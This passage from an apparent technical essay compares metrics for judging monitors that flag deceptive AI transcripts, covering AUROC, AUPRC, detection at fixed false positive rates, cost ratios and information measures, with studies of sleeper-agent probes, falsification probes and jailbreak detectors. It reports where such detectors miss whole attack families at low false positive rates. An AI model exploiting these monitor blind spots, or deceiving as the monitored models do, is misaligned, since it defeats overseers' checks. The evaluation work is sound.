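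A metric that ignores the base rate is suitable here because the researchers decide how often the cue appears, so the share of positives has no meaning outside the experiment. Multiplying the rates also keeps perfect results on one class from offsetting complete failure on the other. A monitor that never reports an influence scores zero, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

Readers can't predict from the score how useful the monitor's flags would be in deployment. If we ignore the adjustment, a product of 0.62 could come from a monitor that detects 62% of cases and raises no false alarms, or from one that detects 79% with a false positive rate of 21%. At a 1% base rate, all of the first monitor's flags would be correct, but only about 4% of the second's would be.

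### AUROC

All these metrics depend on the threshold, which a developer can change without changing the scorer. To compare scorers, researchers usually draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, and report the area under it. This area, the AUROC, is the probability that a random deceptive transcript scores higher than a random honest one, counting ties as half.

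The two thresholds in the worked example divide its scores into three bands:

| | Deceptive transcripts | Honest transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 50% | 0.1% |
| Between the thresholds | 40% | 4.9% |
| Below the loose threshold | 10% | 95% |

If we know only each transcript's band, a random deceptive transcript falls in a higher band than a random honest one with probability 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.8795. Both fall in the same band with probability 0.1151. The AUROC is therefore 0.8795 + 0.1151 / 2 = 0.937. It doesn't depend on the developer's threshold or the base rate.

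AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate (FPR) from 0 to 100%. In the example, 96% of the area comes from FPRs above 5%, where flagged honest transcripts would outnumber flagged deceptive ones by more than five to one. The part of the curve below an FPR of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A scorer with an AUROC of 0.99 could therefore detect all of the deceptive transcripts at an FPR of 1%, or none of them.

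Some researchers fill in the curve by assuming its shape. Straube and Krell describe d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If both classes have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, d′ can be calculated from a single pair of rates. The loose threshold gives a d′ of 2.9 and the strict one 3.1. These values are close, as they should be for one scorer at two settings, whereas J differs greatly between them. But d′ is only as reliable as its assumption about the scores, which real detectors can violate badly at low false positive rates.

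### The precision-recall curve

Many researchers recommend a different curve for rare targets, which plots precision against recall. The area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For the example scorer at a 1% base rate, a common way of calculating it gives

0.5 × 0.835 + 0.4 × 0.154 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.48.

On a balanced test set, the same scorer has an AUPRC of 0.93. A random scorer's AUPRC is approximately the base rate, so 0.48 is far better than chance when 1% of cases are positive. Conversely, Hermary and colleagues point out that an AUPRC of 0.90 may be no better than chance on a benchmark where 90% of cases are anomalies.

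McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the belief that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They derive a formula for each area based on the false positive rates obtained by setting the threshold at each positive case's score. AUROC is one minus the average of these rates. AUPRC is also one minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the share of all cases that score above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives before it is subtracted. The division gives much more weight to false positives at high thresholds. In the worked example, 0.6% of transcripts score above the strict threshold and 5.85% above the loose one, so the same false positive rate has almost ten times the weight at the strict threshold.

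McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if the cases are near the top. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use them, and for uses such as cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest-scoring cases will receive attention, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

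AUPRC can also hide poor performance on part of the data. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly chose the best of 15 small random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other, while choosing by AUROC improved it in both. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, but the bias grew as the base rates diverged. A developer who picks a monitor by its AUPRC over all traffic could similarly favour the products where deception is most common and neglect the rest.

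The belief they dispute is widespread but has little support in the literature. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Their mathematical results are convincing, but their advice for when misses are especially harmful is hard to apply to a safety monitor. They assume that a hospital worried about missed cancers will use a low threshold. A developer monitoring rare deception may be just as worried about misses but unable to use a low threshold, because it would produce more false alarms than reviewers can read. Performance among the highest-scoring transcripts therefore matters a great deal, which is an argument for AUPRC over AUROC. But because that argument depends on limited review capacity, a developer who knows the capacity can measure detection directly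 at the corresponding false positive rate.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

An evaluator can set the threshold so that the classifier flags a chosen share of harmless cases, such as 1%, and report the TPR at that threshold. From these two rates, a reader can calculate mutual information and every metric in the first table for any base rate, which isn't possible from an AUROC or AUPRC.

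Anthropic researchers built probes to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. The AUROC was about 0.99, but detection varied greatly with the threshold. The last two columns show what the measured rates would imply at a 1% base rate:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Precision | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
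| 0.1% | 25.6% | 72% | 18% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 47% | 62% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 16% | 48% |

The probe has a much higher AUROC than the example scorer, but at an FPR of 0.1% it detects about half as many cases as the scorer does at its strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the probe would remove more of the uncertainty than the scorer does at either threshold.

The probe for falsification in AgentDecept has an AUROC of 0.979. The researchers replayed the recorded runs of Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. Each run's score was the highest score of any token the agent wrote. The test contained 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. At an FPR of 1%, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs with falsification (18.9%), while at 5% it caught all of them.

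Even these results are probably too favourable, because the false positive rates are per turn and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs, and 5% would flag more than half. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the true shares lower. Even so, perfect detection at a 5% rate per turn clearly doesn't mean that the probe separates deceptive runs from honest ones at that threshold.

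Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, provide the broadest evidence. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors used the model's internal signals. The researchers ran them on four older open models with twelve families of published attacks, and set the thresholds on harmless prompts from real users. These are the averages over the twelve families for Llama 3:

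| Detector | AUROC | Detection at a 1% target FPR | Detection at a 5% target FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK has the highest AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) the simple linear probe detects more than twice as many attacks. The probe's 41.6% detection rate is the best of any internal detector on any of the four models at that FPR. The FPR is uncertain because the researchers checked it on 500 harmless prompts, and 1% of those is only five. The comparison isn't a definitive ranking either, because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.

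Averages over attack families hide even larger failures. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model missed more than 80% of some sizeable family despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 for it. For one family on Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of attacks. If the scores of both classes had followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would have implied detecting more than half, so an estimate of low-FPR detection from AUROC or d′ would have been far too high. The scores in a family can also lie so close together that a small change in threshold greatly changes the detection rate. For the same family on Llama 2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

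The appropriate FPR depends on the base rate. For more than half of all flags to be correct, the FPR must be lower than the TPR times the odds of the property. At a 1% base rate and a 50% TPR, the FPR must be below about 0.5%. Calculator hacking has a base rate of about 0.035%, so even a monitor that caught every case would need an FPR below about 0.035%. Reporting detection at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% is therefore enough for many uses, but those rates are all too high for calculator hacking. A ROC curve with both axes on logarithmic scales makes low rates readable, if the test has enough harmless cases to measure them.

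A threshold set for a fixed FPR on one dataset may also give a different FPR on other data. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Detection rates also depend on a detector's reference examples. On Llama 3, replacing some of MTK's harmful reference examples with ones resembling the attack family it had missed raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change didn't improve detection of the targeted family and lowered the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection separately for each attack family, along with the FPR on realistic traffic. Their attackers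 didn't try to evade the detectors, so detection could be lower against attackers who do.

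## When a miss costs more than a false alarm

None of the metrics so far uses what a developer often knows best, which is how much worse it is to miss a deceptive transcript than to flag an honest one. The cost ratio expresses this as the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. If a false alarm costs one unit and the cost ratio is r, then

total cost = r × misses + false alarms.

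The expected cost per transcript is the total cost divided by the number of transcripts, which equals base rate × (1 − TPR) × r + (1 − base rate) × FPR, where r is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm.

The formula assigns no cost to hits and correct passes, although a reviewer also spends time on a correct flag. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by subtracting the cost of a hit from the cost of a miss, and the cost of a correct pass from the cost of a false alarm. The cost of a miss is then how much more is lost by missing a transcript than by flagging it.

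### The cheapest option at each cost ratio

An evaluator with the scorer from the worked example has four options, because she can also flag nothing or flag everything. For 100,000 transcripts at a 1% base rate, the costs in units of one false alarm are:

| Cost ratio | Never flag | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **100** | 149 | 4,960 | 99,000 |
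| 1 | 1,000 | **599** | 5,050 | 99,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | **5,099** | 5,950 | 99,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 50,099 | **14,950** | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,099 | 104,950 | **99,000** |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 4,851 false alarms and removes 400 misses. The two thresholds are therefore equally good at a cost ratio of 4,851 / 400, where one miss is as bad as about 12 false alarms. By the same calculation, never flagging is best below a ratio of about 0.2, the strict threshold is best from there to 12, the loose threshold is best from 12 to about 940, and flagging everything is best at higher ratios.

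Each boundary equals the odds against deception in one band of scores. The band between the two thresholds contains 400 deceptive transcripts and 4,851 honest ones, or odds of about 12 to 1, so flagging it is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, if a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a transcript is worthwhile when its probability of deception is above 1 / (1 + r).

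The two thresholds provide almost the same mutual information, 0.033 and 0.032 bits per transcript, so an evaluator who looked only at this measure might overlook how much they can differ in value. If a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the loose threshold's loss is more than eight times the strict one's. If a miss counts 100 times as much, the strict threshold's loss is more than three times the loose one's.

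If only 0.1% of transcripts are deceptive instead of 1%, all the boundaries are about ten times higher. The strict threshold is then the best choice when a miss is between 2 and 122 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who considers a miss 50 times as bad should therefore use the loose threshold at a 1% base rate and the strict one at 0.1%.

### Blackwell's ordering

Sometimes one set of verdicts is at least as useful as another, however we weigh misses against false alarms. Suppose a colleague takes the loose threshold's verdicts and tosses a coin for each flag, cancelling it on heads. Her verdicts catch 45% of deceptive transcripts with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Anyone with the original verdicts could do the same, so hers are never more useful.

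The statistician David Blackwell developed this idea into a theorem in 1953. As *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) describes it, one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when you can reproduce the second by passing the first through a further random step. That step has to add "the same noise" in every state, in the words of *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), so the odds of the colleague's coin can't depend on whether a transcript is deceptive.

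When two yes-or-no classifiers are both better than chance, one dominates the other if its flags are at least as strong evidence for deception and its passes are at least as strong evidence for honesty. Neither threshold in the worked example dominates the other. A flag from the strict threshold provides 9.0 bits of evidence for deception, compared with 4.2 from the loose one, but a pass from the loose threshold provides 3.2 bits of evidence for honesty, compared with 1.0 from the strict one.

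Trying to imitate one threshold with the other shows the same thing. Someone with only the strict verdicts could reach a true positive rate of 90% by randomly flagging 80% of the items that passed, but the false positive rate would be about 80%, compared with 5% at the loose threshold. Someone with only the loose verdicts could match the strict threshold's true positive rate of 50% by randomly keeping five of every nine flags, but the false positive rate would be 2.8% instead of 0.1%.

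When one classifier does dominate another, its mutual information must be at least as high, because adding noise can't increase mutual information. Its Youden's J must be at least as high too. Its accuracy can be lower, because accuracy is calculated as if every verdict were final, whereas Blackwell's guarantee is for a person who is free to ignore a verdict. Cancelling half of the loose flags reduces errors from 5,050 to 3,025, so accuracy rises even though the verdicts have become less useful.

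A classifier with more mutual information may still be worse for a particular decision, because, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, its usefulness depends on how much of that information is relevant to the decision. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Two thresholds on the same scorer are usually such a pair, since lowering the threshold normally makes a flag weaker evidence that the target is present and a pass stronger evidence that it is absent.

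For scorers with many thresholds, *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) gives an equivalent condition in terms of errors. One scorer dominates another if, for every way of turning the second scorer's output into verdicts, the first has a way that produces no more misses and no more false alarms. An evaluator can check this by drawing both ROC curves, joining the points of each with straight lines and filling in any dents. If one curve is never below the other, its scorer dominates, so she needs to know the costs only if the curves cross.

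### Hu's comparison as one class becomes rare

Mutual information doesn't ask for a cost ratio, but a threshold chosen to maximise it makes the same trade-off as some cost ratio would. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, worked out which one. By a Bayesian classifier he means one that minimises expected cost, and by a mutual-information classifier one that maximises the share of uncertainty removed. In his main example, the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The Bayesian classifier treats both errors as equally bad. The last column uses Hu's formula for the equivalent cost ratio, which is the odds against the property for a case exactly at the threshold, and applies it to the thresholds he reports:

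| Base rate | Miss rate, Bayesian | Miss rate, mutual information | False positive rate, mutual information | Cost ratio implied by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 53.9% | 26.4% | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 90.3% | 33.1% | 5.9% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 34.3% | 5.5% | 303 |
| 0.01% | about 100% | 34.5% | 5.5% | about 3,000 |

Hu proves that, for bell-shaped scores and equal costs, the Bayesian classifier misses every rare case in the limit as the base rate approaches zero. The mutual-information classifier's threshold instead settles near a fixed value, so it still catches about two-thirds of them. But its false positive rate also stays close to 5.5%, so it raises about nine false alarms for each hit at a base rate of 1%, and more than 800 at 0.01%.

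The implied cost ratio rises about tenfold each time the property becomes ten times rarer. Maximising mutual information is therefore like assuming that a miss gets worse in proportion to the property's rarity. That may be true of some dangers, but the formula applies the same weighting to every property, including trivial ones. Calculator hacking, for example, is rare in ChatGPT traffic, but a missed case does not become more harmful as the behaviour becomes rarer.

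The spread of a class's scores, as well as its rarity, affects how heavily mutual information weights errors on that class. In another of Hu's examples, the classes are equally common but one has more widely spread scores. Mutual information then weights errors on the narrower class twice as heavily, regardless of their consequences.

The difference is most extreme in a third example, where the target makes up 20% of cases and its scores lie in the middle of a wider distribution of harmless scores. The probability of the target never exceeds one in three at any score, so a Bayesian classifier that treats both errors as equally bad never flags anything and is wrong in 20% of cases. The mutual-information classifier misses only 7.65% of targets but is wrong in 51.4% of all cases, because it flags most of the harmless ones. Hu calls this low miss rate "really meaningful in applications", which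 is true if a miss is about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio the classifier's threshold implies. If the two errors are equally bad, never flagging is much better.

### The case for a measure without free parameters

Hu mainly argues that people seldom know the costs, and that supplying them requires a subjective judgement. Mutual information needs only the class frequencies and the distribution of scores, so he describes it as relying on the data alone. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) applies the idea in a training method that maximises normalised mutual information when no costs are available.

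The argument is strongest for classifiers that can return "unsure". A developer then has to set six costs, one for each combination of true class and verdict, and may not know what an "unsure" should cost. Hu proves that at most two independent quantities derived from these six costs affect the result, so very different cost tables can produce the same classifier. In one of his examples, one table treats the two kinds of error as equally bad and another treats one as about three times as bad as the other, yet both produce the same verdicts. Mutual information determines the boundaries of the "unsure" region without any of these costs. In the example with the hidden target, allowing "unsure" lowers the miss rate to 4.1%, with 29.1% of cases marked "unsure".

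Hu recommends the Bayesian classifier, which minimizes expected cost, when the costs are known exactly, and suggests mutual information as a starting point when they aren't. He calls the two approaches complementary. He acknowledges that his analysis assumes perfect knowledge of the score distributions, which makes it more useful as theory than as a practical method.

### The decision theorists' reply

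A measure without free parameters still weights misses relative to false alarms, even though nobody chose the weights. Lombardo and colleagues argue that common metrics in general set such weights "in an uncontrolled and potentially incorrect manner". With mutual information, the relative weight even depends on the classifier being measured. At the loose threshold, turning one miss into a hit raises mutual information as much as removing 30 false alarms, compared with fewer than 3 at the strict threshold.

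Dyrland and colleagues call one version of this mistake scarcity bias, which is inferring from a class's rarity that classifying it correctly must be especially valuable. They argue that only a weighted sum of the four counts is an acceptable metric, and they want evaluators to estimate how common each class is separately from how much each outcome matters.

Dyrland and colleagues' main illustration is less convincing than their argument. A factory sorts components into long-lived and short-lived, with equal numbers of each. Classifier A is 62% accurate and classifier B is 75% accurate, and B also has higher precision, F1 and Matthews correlation. But the factory loses 335 units of money each time it mistakes a short-lived component for a long-lived one, which happens on 18% of components with B and 15% with A. The factory therefore earns 3.5 units per component with A and loses 3.5 with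 B. Mutual information, which Dyrland and colleagues didn't test, is also higher for B, at 0.20 bits compared with 0.04 for A.

However, the factory would earn 65 units per component if it ignored both classifiers and treated every component as short-lived. B also dominates A in Blackwell's sense, because randomly changing 39% of B's "long-lived" verdicts and 13% of its "short-lived" ones would reproduce A's verdicts. B's verdicts are therefore more informative, and the factory loses money because it follows them when they aren't reliable enough for the stakes. The example does show that an evaluator has to compare costs before acting on verdicts, and should include the option of giving every case the same answer.

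The worked example makes the case better, because neither threshold dominates the other and only the cost ratio can settle the choice.

Lombardo and colleagues propose a metric that is easier to read than a total cost. Their weighted accuracy counts each deceptive transcript r times:

weighted accuracy = (r × hits + correct passes) / (r × deceptive transcripts + honest transcripts).

Cost-weighted accuracy is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that is always wrong. On a given set of transcripts, it always ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost. It equals ordinary accuracy when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. It equals balanced accuracy when the ratio of a miss's cost to a false alarm's cost equals the odds against the property, so balancing the classes is appropriate only at that ratio.

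Lombardo and colleagues tested how well other metrics track cost by simulating two business problems, predicting which customers will leave and which borrowers will default, over a wide range of base rates and cost ratios. The cost of an error varied by customer. Youden's J, kappa and the Matthews correlation agreed with total cost mainly where the cost ratio was close to the odds against the property. Weighted accuracy with average costs agreed almost everywhere. The simulated classifiers chose whom to flag at random, so the results are better evidence of how the metrics respond to the number of flags than of how they would rank good detectors.

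Average costs gave poor agreement when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than 60% of the revenue. A sabotage monitor could easily have the same problem, because one missed act may do more harm than all the others together. No metric based on the four counts can then measure how much harm the misses did, so an evaluator has to look at which cases the monitor missed.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

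AUROC also hides assumptions about costs. In 2009 David Hand showed that, if a user always sets the threshold to minimise cost, AUROC is equivalent to an average of expected costs over a range of cost ratios, weighted in a way that depends on the classifier's own scores. Two classifiers evaluated on the same transcripts are therefore measured under different assumptions about how bad a miss is. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), compare this to letting the choice of measuring instrument depend on the object being measured.

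Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. The evaluator decides how likely each value of c is, where c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. She finds the threshold with the lowest cost for each value of c, averages the resulting costs, and rescales the average so that higher scores are better and a perfect classifier scores 1. Hand recommends reporting H twice, once with a distribution that reflects the researcher's own beliefs about the costs and once with a standard distribution that makes results comparable.

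The original standard, a bell-like curve called Beta(2,2), is a poor choice for safety monitors. It is symmetrical around equal costs and gives a combined probability of less than 2% to cost ratios above 12, where the loose threshold is better. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later preferred a standard that is asymmetrical when the classes are unbalanced. This standard allows for costly misses, but it derives the assumed costs from the class frequencies, which Dyrland and colleagues warn against.

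Hand's critics reject the idea that AUROC is incoherent. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) reports a result by Flach and colleagues that AUROC is also a simple function of expected cost under a uniform distribution of costs, if thresholds are drawn from a particular distribution rather than optimized for each cost. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary. The result by Flach and colleagues gives AUROC a coherent interpretation, but a developer who deploys a monitor chooses its threshold with the consequences in mind, so her situation is closer to Hand's version of the problem, which assumes the best threshold for each cost.

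Mutual information is an average of the same kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves that measures of information can be written as weighted sums of the savings on simple decisions, and that the weights determine which measure results. When the costs of a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, mutual information spreads the weights evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios from 1 to 10 get as much total weight as ratios from 10 to 100. With these weights, the loose threshold's savings, compared with the better constant answer at each ratio, add up to exactly the 3,324 bits per 100,000 transcripts calculated from the four counts.

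This explains why the two thresholds almost tie. Strict verdicts can improve a decision at cost ratios between 0.2 and 198, and loose verdicts at ratios between 5.5 and 940. Averaged over every order of magnitude, their savings are nearly equal. Mutual information is therefore a reasonable summary for an evaluator who can't even roughly estimate the costs, or who is publishing results for users with very different costs.

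If one set of verdicts has to serve every purpose, it is right to average the costs first and then choose one threshold for that average, as Dyrland and colleagues would recommend. But if each user can learn her own costs before deciding how to act, it is better to find the best decision for each cost and then average the results, as the H-measure and mutual information do.

### When the costs are unknown

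An evaluator who doesn't know the cost ratio can report the base rate and the range of ratios over which each option has the lowest expected cost. A developer then only has to judge which range her own ratio falls in. In the worked example, a developer whose best guess is 50 would choose the loose threshold, and that would still be the right choice if the true ratio were a quarter of her guess or four times it.

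When the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is uncertain, the result of averaging depends on which cost is held fixed. Suppose the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. If a false alarm always costs one unit, a miss costs about 500 on average, which favours the loose threshold. If a miss always costs one unit, a false alarm costs about 0.5 on average, which gives a ratio of about 2 and favours the strict threshold. The evaluator has to decide which cost is uncertain and express both in the same unit, such as money or hours of work.

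Dyrland and colleagues argue that even poor estimates of how good or bad each outcome is are better than none. They simulated pairs of classifiers, scaled the value of the four outcomes from 0 to 1, and added random errors to those values. With typical errors of 0.1, the estimated values ranked about 4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.7% for accuracy, the best of the standard metrics they tested. But this result may not hold when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, a false alarm differs from a correct pass by only 0.01 on their scale, and an error of 0.1 is ten times that difference. For a safety monitor, estimating how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, to the nearest order of magnitude, is more useful than estimating each value to within 0.1.

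Developers can decide how heavily to weight misses after they train a classifier. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of making misses count 99 times as much as other errors when a neural network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers trained one network with the weights and another without them, then adjusted the second network's probabilities to account for the weights. Over five runs, the second network's average loss on the weighted objective was 7% lower. Adjusting afterwards also gave a lower average loss in all six other comparisons, which covered other weightings for X-rays and two sets of ordinary photographs. The gains in the final classifications were smaller and sometimes zero.

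Autor and colleagues argue that this happens because heavy weights make it nearly optimal to predict pneumonia for almost every patient, so learning to tell patients apart barely reduces the network's training loss. Their evidence comes from images, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed. If the finding also holds for probes, a developer could train one scorer without weighting misses more heavily, and each team could set a threshold based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm in its own use.

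## How much information is lost between the evidence and the flag

Reducing a classifier's scores to flags can discard information. At a 1% base rate, the example scorer's three score bands provide 0.0452 bits per transcript about deception, but its flags provide only 0.0332 bits at the loose threshold and 0.0315 at the strict one. The scores may also leave out much of the information about deception in the transcript or the model's activations. To improve a classifier, a developer needs to know which step loses the information.

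### The data-processing inequality

A classifier calculates its verdict from some evidence, such as the text of a transcript. According to the data-processing inequality, the verdict can't provide more information about the hidden property than that evidence does:

I(property; flag) ≤ I(property; evidence).

The proof works out in two ways how much the evidence and the flag provide together. Someone who already has the evidence learns nothing more about the property from the flag, because the flag depends only on the evidence. Together they therefore provide I(property; evidence). Someone who starts with the flag has I(property; flag) and gains the rest by looking at the evidence. Setting the two totals equal gives

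I(property; flag) = I(property; evidence) − I(property; evidence | flag).

The last term is the information the evidence could still add for someone who knows the flag, which is exactly the information the classifier lost. This term is never negative, which proves the inequality.

"Evidence" here means everything the classifier consults about the case, so a judge that also receives a reference answer has more evidence. Better training helps a classifier use the evidence but can't add facts about the transcript that are missing from it. Activations are a different kind of evidence and have their own limit. A probe that reads them may therefore detect a secret goal that leaves no trace in the text.

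### What a threshold discards

At a 1% base rate, the scorer's three bands look like this:

| Band | Share of deceptive transcripts | Share of honest transcripts | Transcripts per 100,000 | Probability of deception | Evidence for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 599 | 83.5% | +9.0 bits |
| Middle | 40% | 4.9% | 5,251 | 7.6% | +3.0 bits |
| Low | 10% | 95% | 94,150 | 0.1% | −3.2 bits |

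The uncertainty left after learning a transcript's band is the entropy within each band, weighted by the band's share of transcripts:

0.0060 × 0.647 + 0.0525 × 0.389 + 0.9415 × 0.012 = 0.0356 bits.

Subtracting this from the initial 0.0808 bits gives 0.0452 bits, so the bands remove 56% of the uncertainty. A threshold merges scores, which loses information unless those scores are equally strong evidence. The loose threshold merges the high and middle bands and loses 26% of the 0.0452 bits. The strict threshold merges the middle and low bands and loses 30%.

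The lost information matters when a reviewer combines the flag with other evidence. It doesn't matter if she knows how bad each kind of error is, has set the best threshold accordingly and will act on the flag alone. Suppose a second check has the loose threshold's error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the scorer. If both checks flag a transcript, the probability of deception is 99% if the score was in the high band and 60% if it was in the middle band. A reviewer who knows only that both checks flagged the transcript would estimate 77% in either case.

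Developers can avoid this loss with little extra storage by saving the score, or the verdicts at both thresholds, next to each flag. The bands summarize the scores, so the full scores provide at least 0.0452 bits.

### Losses in the features and in the classifier

A detector can lose information before it computes a score. *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a second 2006 paper by Gu, Fogla and colleagues, divides an intrusion detector into two steps. The detector first reduces network traffic to features, such as the protocol and duration of a connection, and then classifies the features. C_ID, the share of uncertainty that the alarms remove, equals the share that the features could remove minus the share that the classifier loses.

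Three standard classifiers were tested on a public dataset of network connections described by 41 features. About 80% of the test connections were attacks, so each normal connection was counted 4,000 times to lower the base rate of attacks to 0.1%.

| | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 87.6% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
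| Uncertainty the features could remove | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Lost by the classifier | 40.0% | 53.9% | 58.9% |
| C_ID | 56.4% | 42.6% | 37.6% |

The features lost information about only one type of attack, which abuses the network-management protocol SNMP. Of its 7,741 records, 7,593 had exactly the same features as some normal connection, so no classifier using those features could have told them apart. Gu and colleagues suggest adding a feature that records whether a connection uses SNMP.

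Better features don't help much if the classifier can't use them. A decision tree with 22 of the features had a C_ID of 40.0%. Adding the other 19 raised the share of the uncertainty that the features could remove from 80.9% to 96.4%, but C_ID rose only to 42.6% because the classifier's own loss grew from 40.9% to 53.9%.

The equation is sound, but Gu and colleagues use a flawed method to estimate the features' share. There are too many possible combinations of features to analyse one by one, so the researchers sort them into three groups: those that occur only in normal traffic, only in attacks, or in both. This discards how strongly each combination in the last group points to an attack. All three bands of the example scorer contain both deceptive and honest transcripts, so they would all fall into that group. The scores would then appear unable to remove any uncertainty, even though the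 strict threshold's flags remove 39% of it.

With very detailed features, the method has the opposite fault. Two transcripts almost never produce identical activations, so nearly every set of activations in a test would appear in only one class. The method would therefore give activations a near-perfect score even if they had nothing to do with deception.

### Usable information

Even if an evaluator could measure all the information in a model's activations, the probe she can run in practice might miss much of it. Suppose two features inside a model are each active in half of all transcripts, independently of each other, and a transcript is deceptive exactly when one is active without the other. Together the features determine whether a transcript is deceptive, so they provide 1 bit of information. A logistic regression on them provides no information, because it only adds up weighted features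 and neither feature alone makes deception more likely. If a later layer of the model calculates whether exactly one feature is active, a logistic regression on that layer can recover the full bit.

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2020. An evaluator chooses a class of predictors, such as all logistic regressions on one layer, and calculates

usable information = H(property) − the lowest average of log₂(1/p) that any predictor in the class achieves,

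where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the true answer. If the class contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a restricted class it is at most that, and processing can raise it, as the later layer does in the example.

In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to brain scans. They inserted artificial lesions into images from healthy adults, degraded the images to imitate a weaker scanner, and trained a network to restore them. They then used other networks, built from two to six modules, to detect the lesions. In one setting, restoration helped the networks with fewer than four modules and hurt the larger ones. Restoration can't add information about whether a lesion is present, but it can make the remaining information easier for a small network to use.

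With balanced training data, usable information rose almost linearly with AUROC. In a task with three classes, usable information tracked accuracy less closely. Between two stages of training one network, accuracy rose from 0.96 to 0.97 while usable information rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

The researchers then trained on unbalanced data, with 8,904 images without a lesion and 1,781 with one. Going from five modules to six raised usable information on the degraded images by 3.9% and AUROC by 1.3%. In the unbalanced version of the three-class task, the same change raised usable information by 13.4% and accuracy by 0.4%. Lu and colleagues conclude that usable information still registers improvements when the other metrics are near their ceiling.

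This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. It uses training images to calculate usable information but test images to calculate AUROC and accuracy. A larger network can fit its training images better without improving on new ones, and that alone could produce the pattern. Percentage changes in metrics with different scales are also hard to compare, and lesions are not very rare in this dataset, since they appear in 17% of the training images. The theoretical case is stronger, because usable information, unlike AUROC, depends on how much probability a classifier gives to the right answer. An evaluator should calculate it on transcripts that the classifier has not seen, where overfitting lowers the result instead of raising it.

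### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

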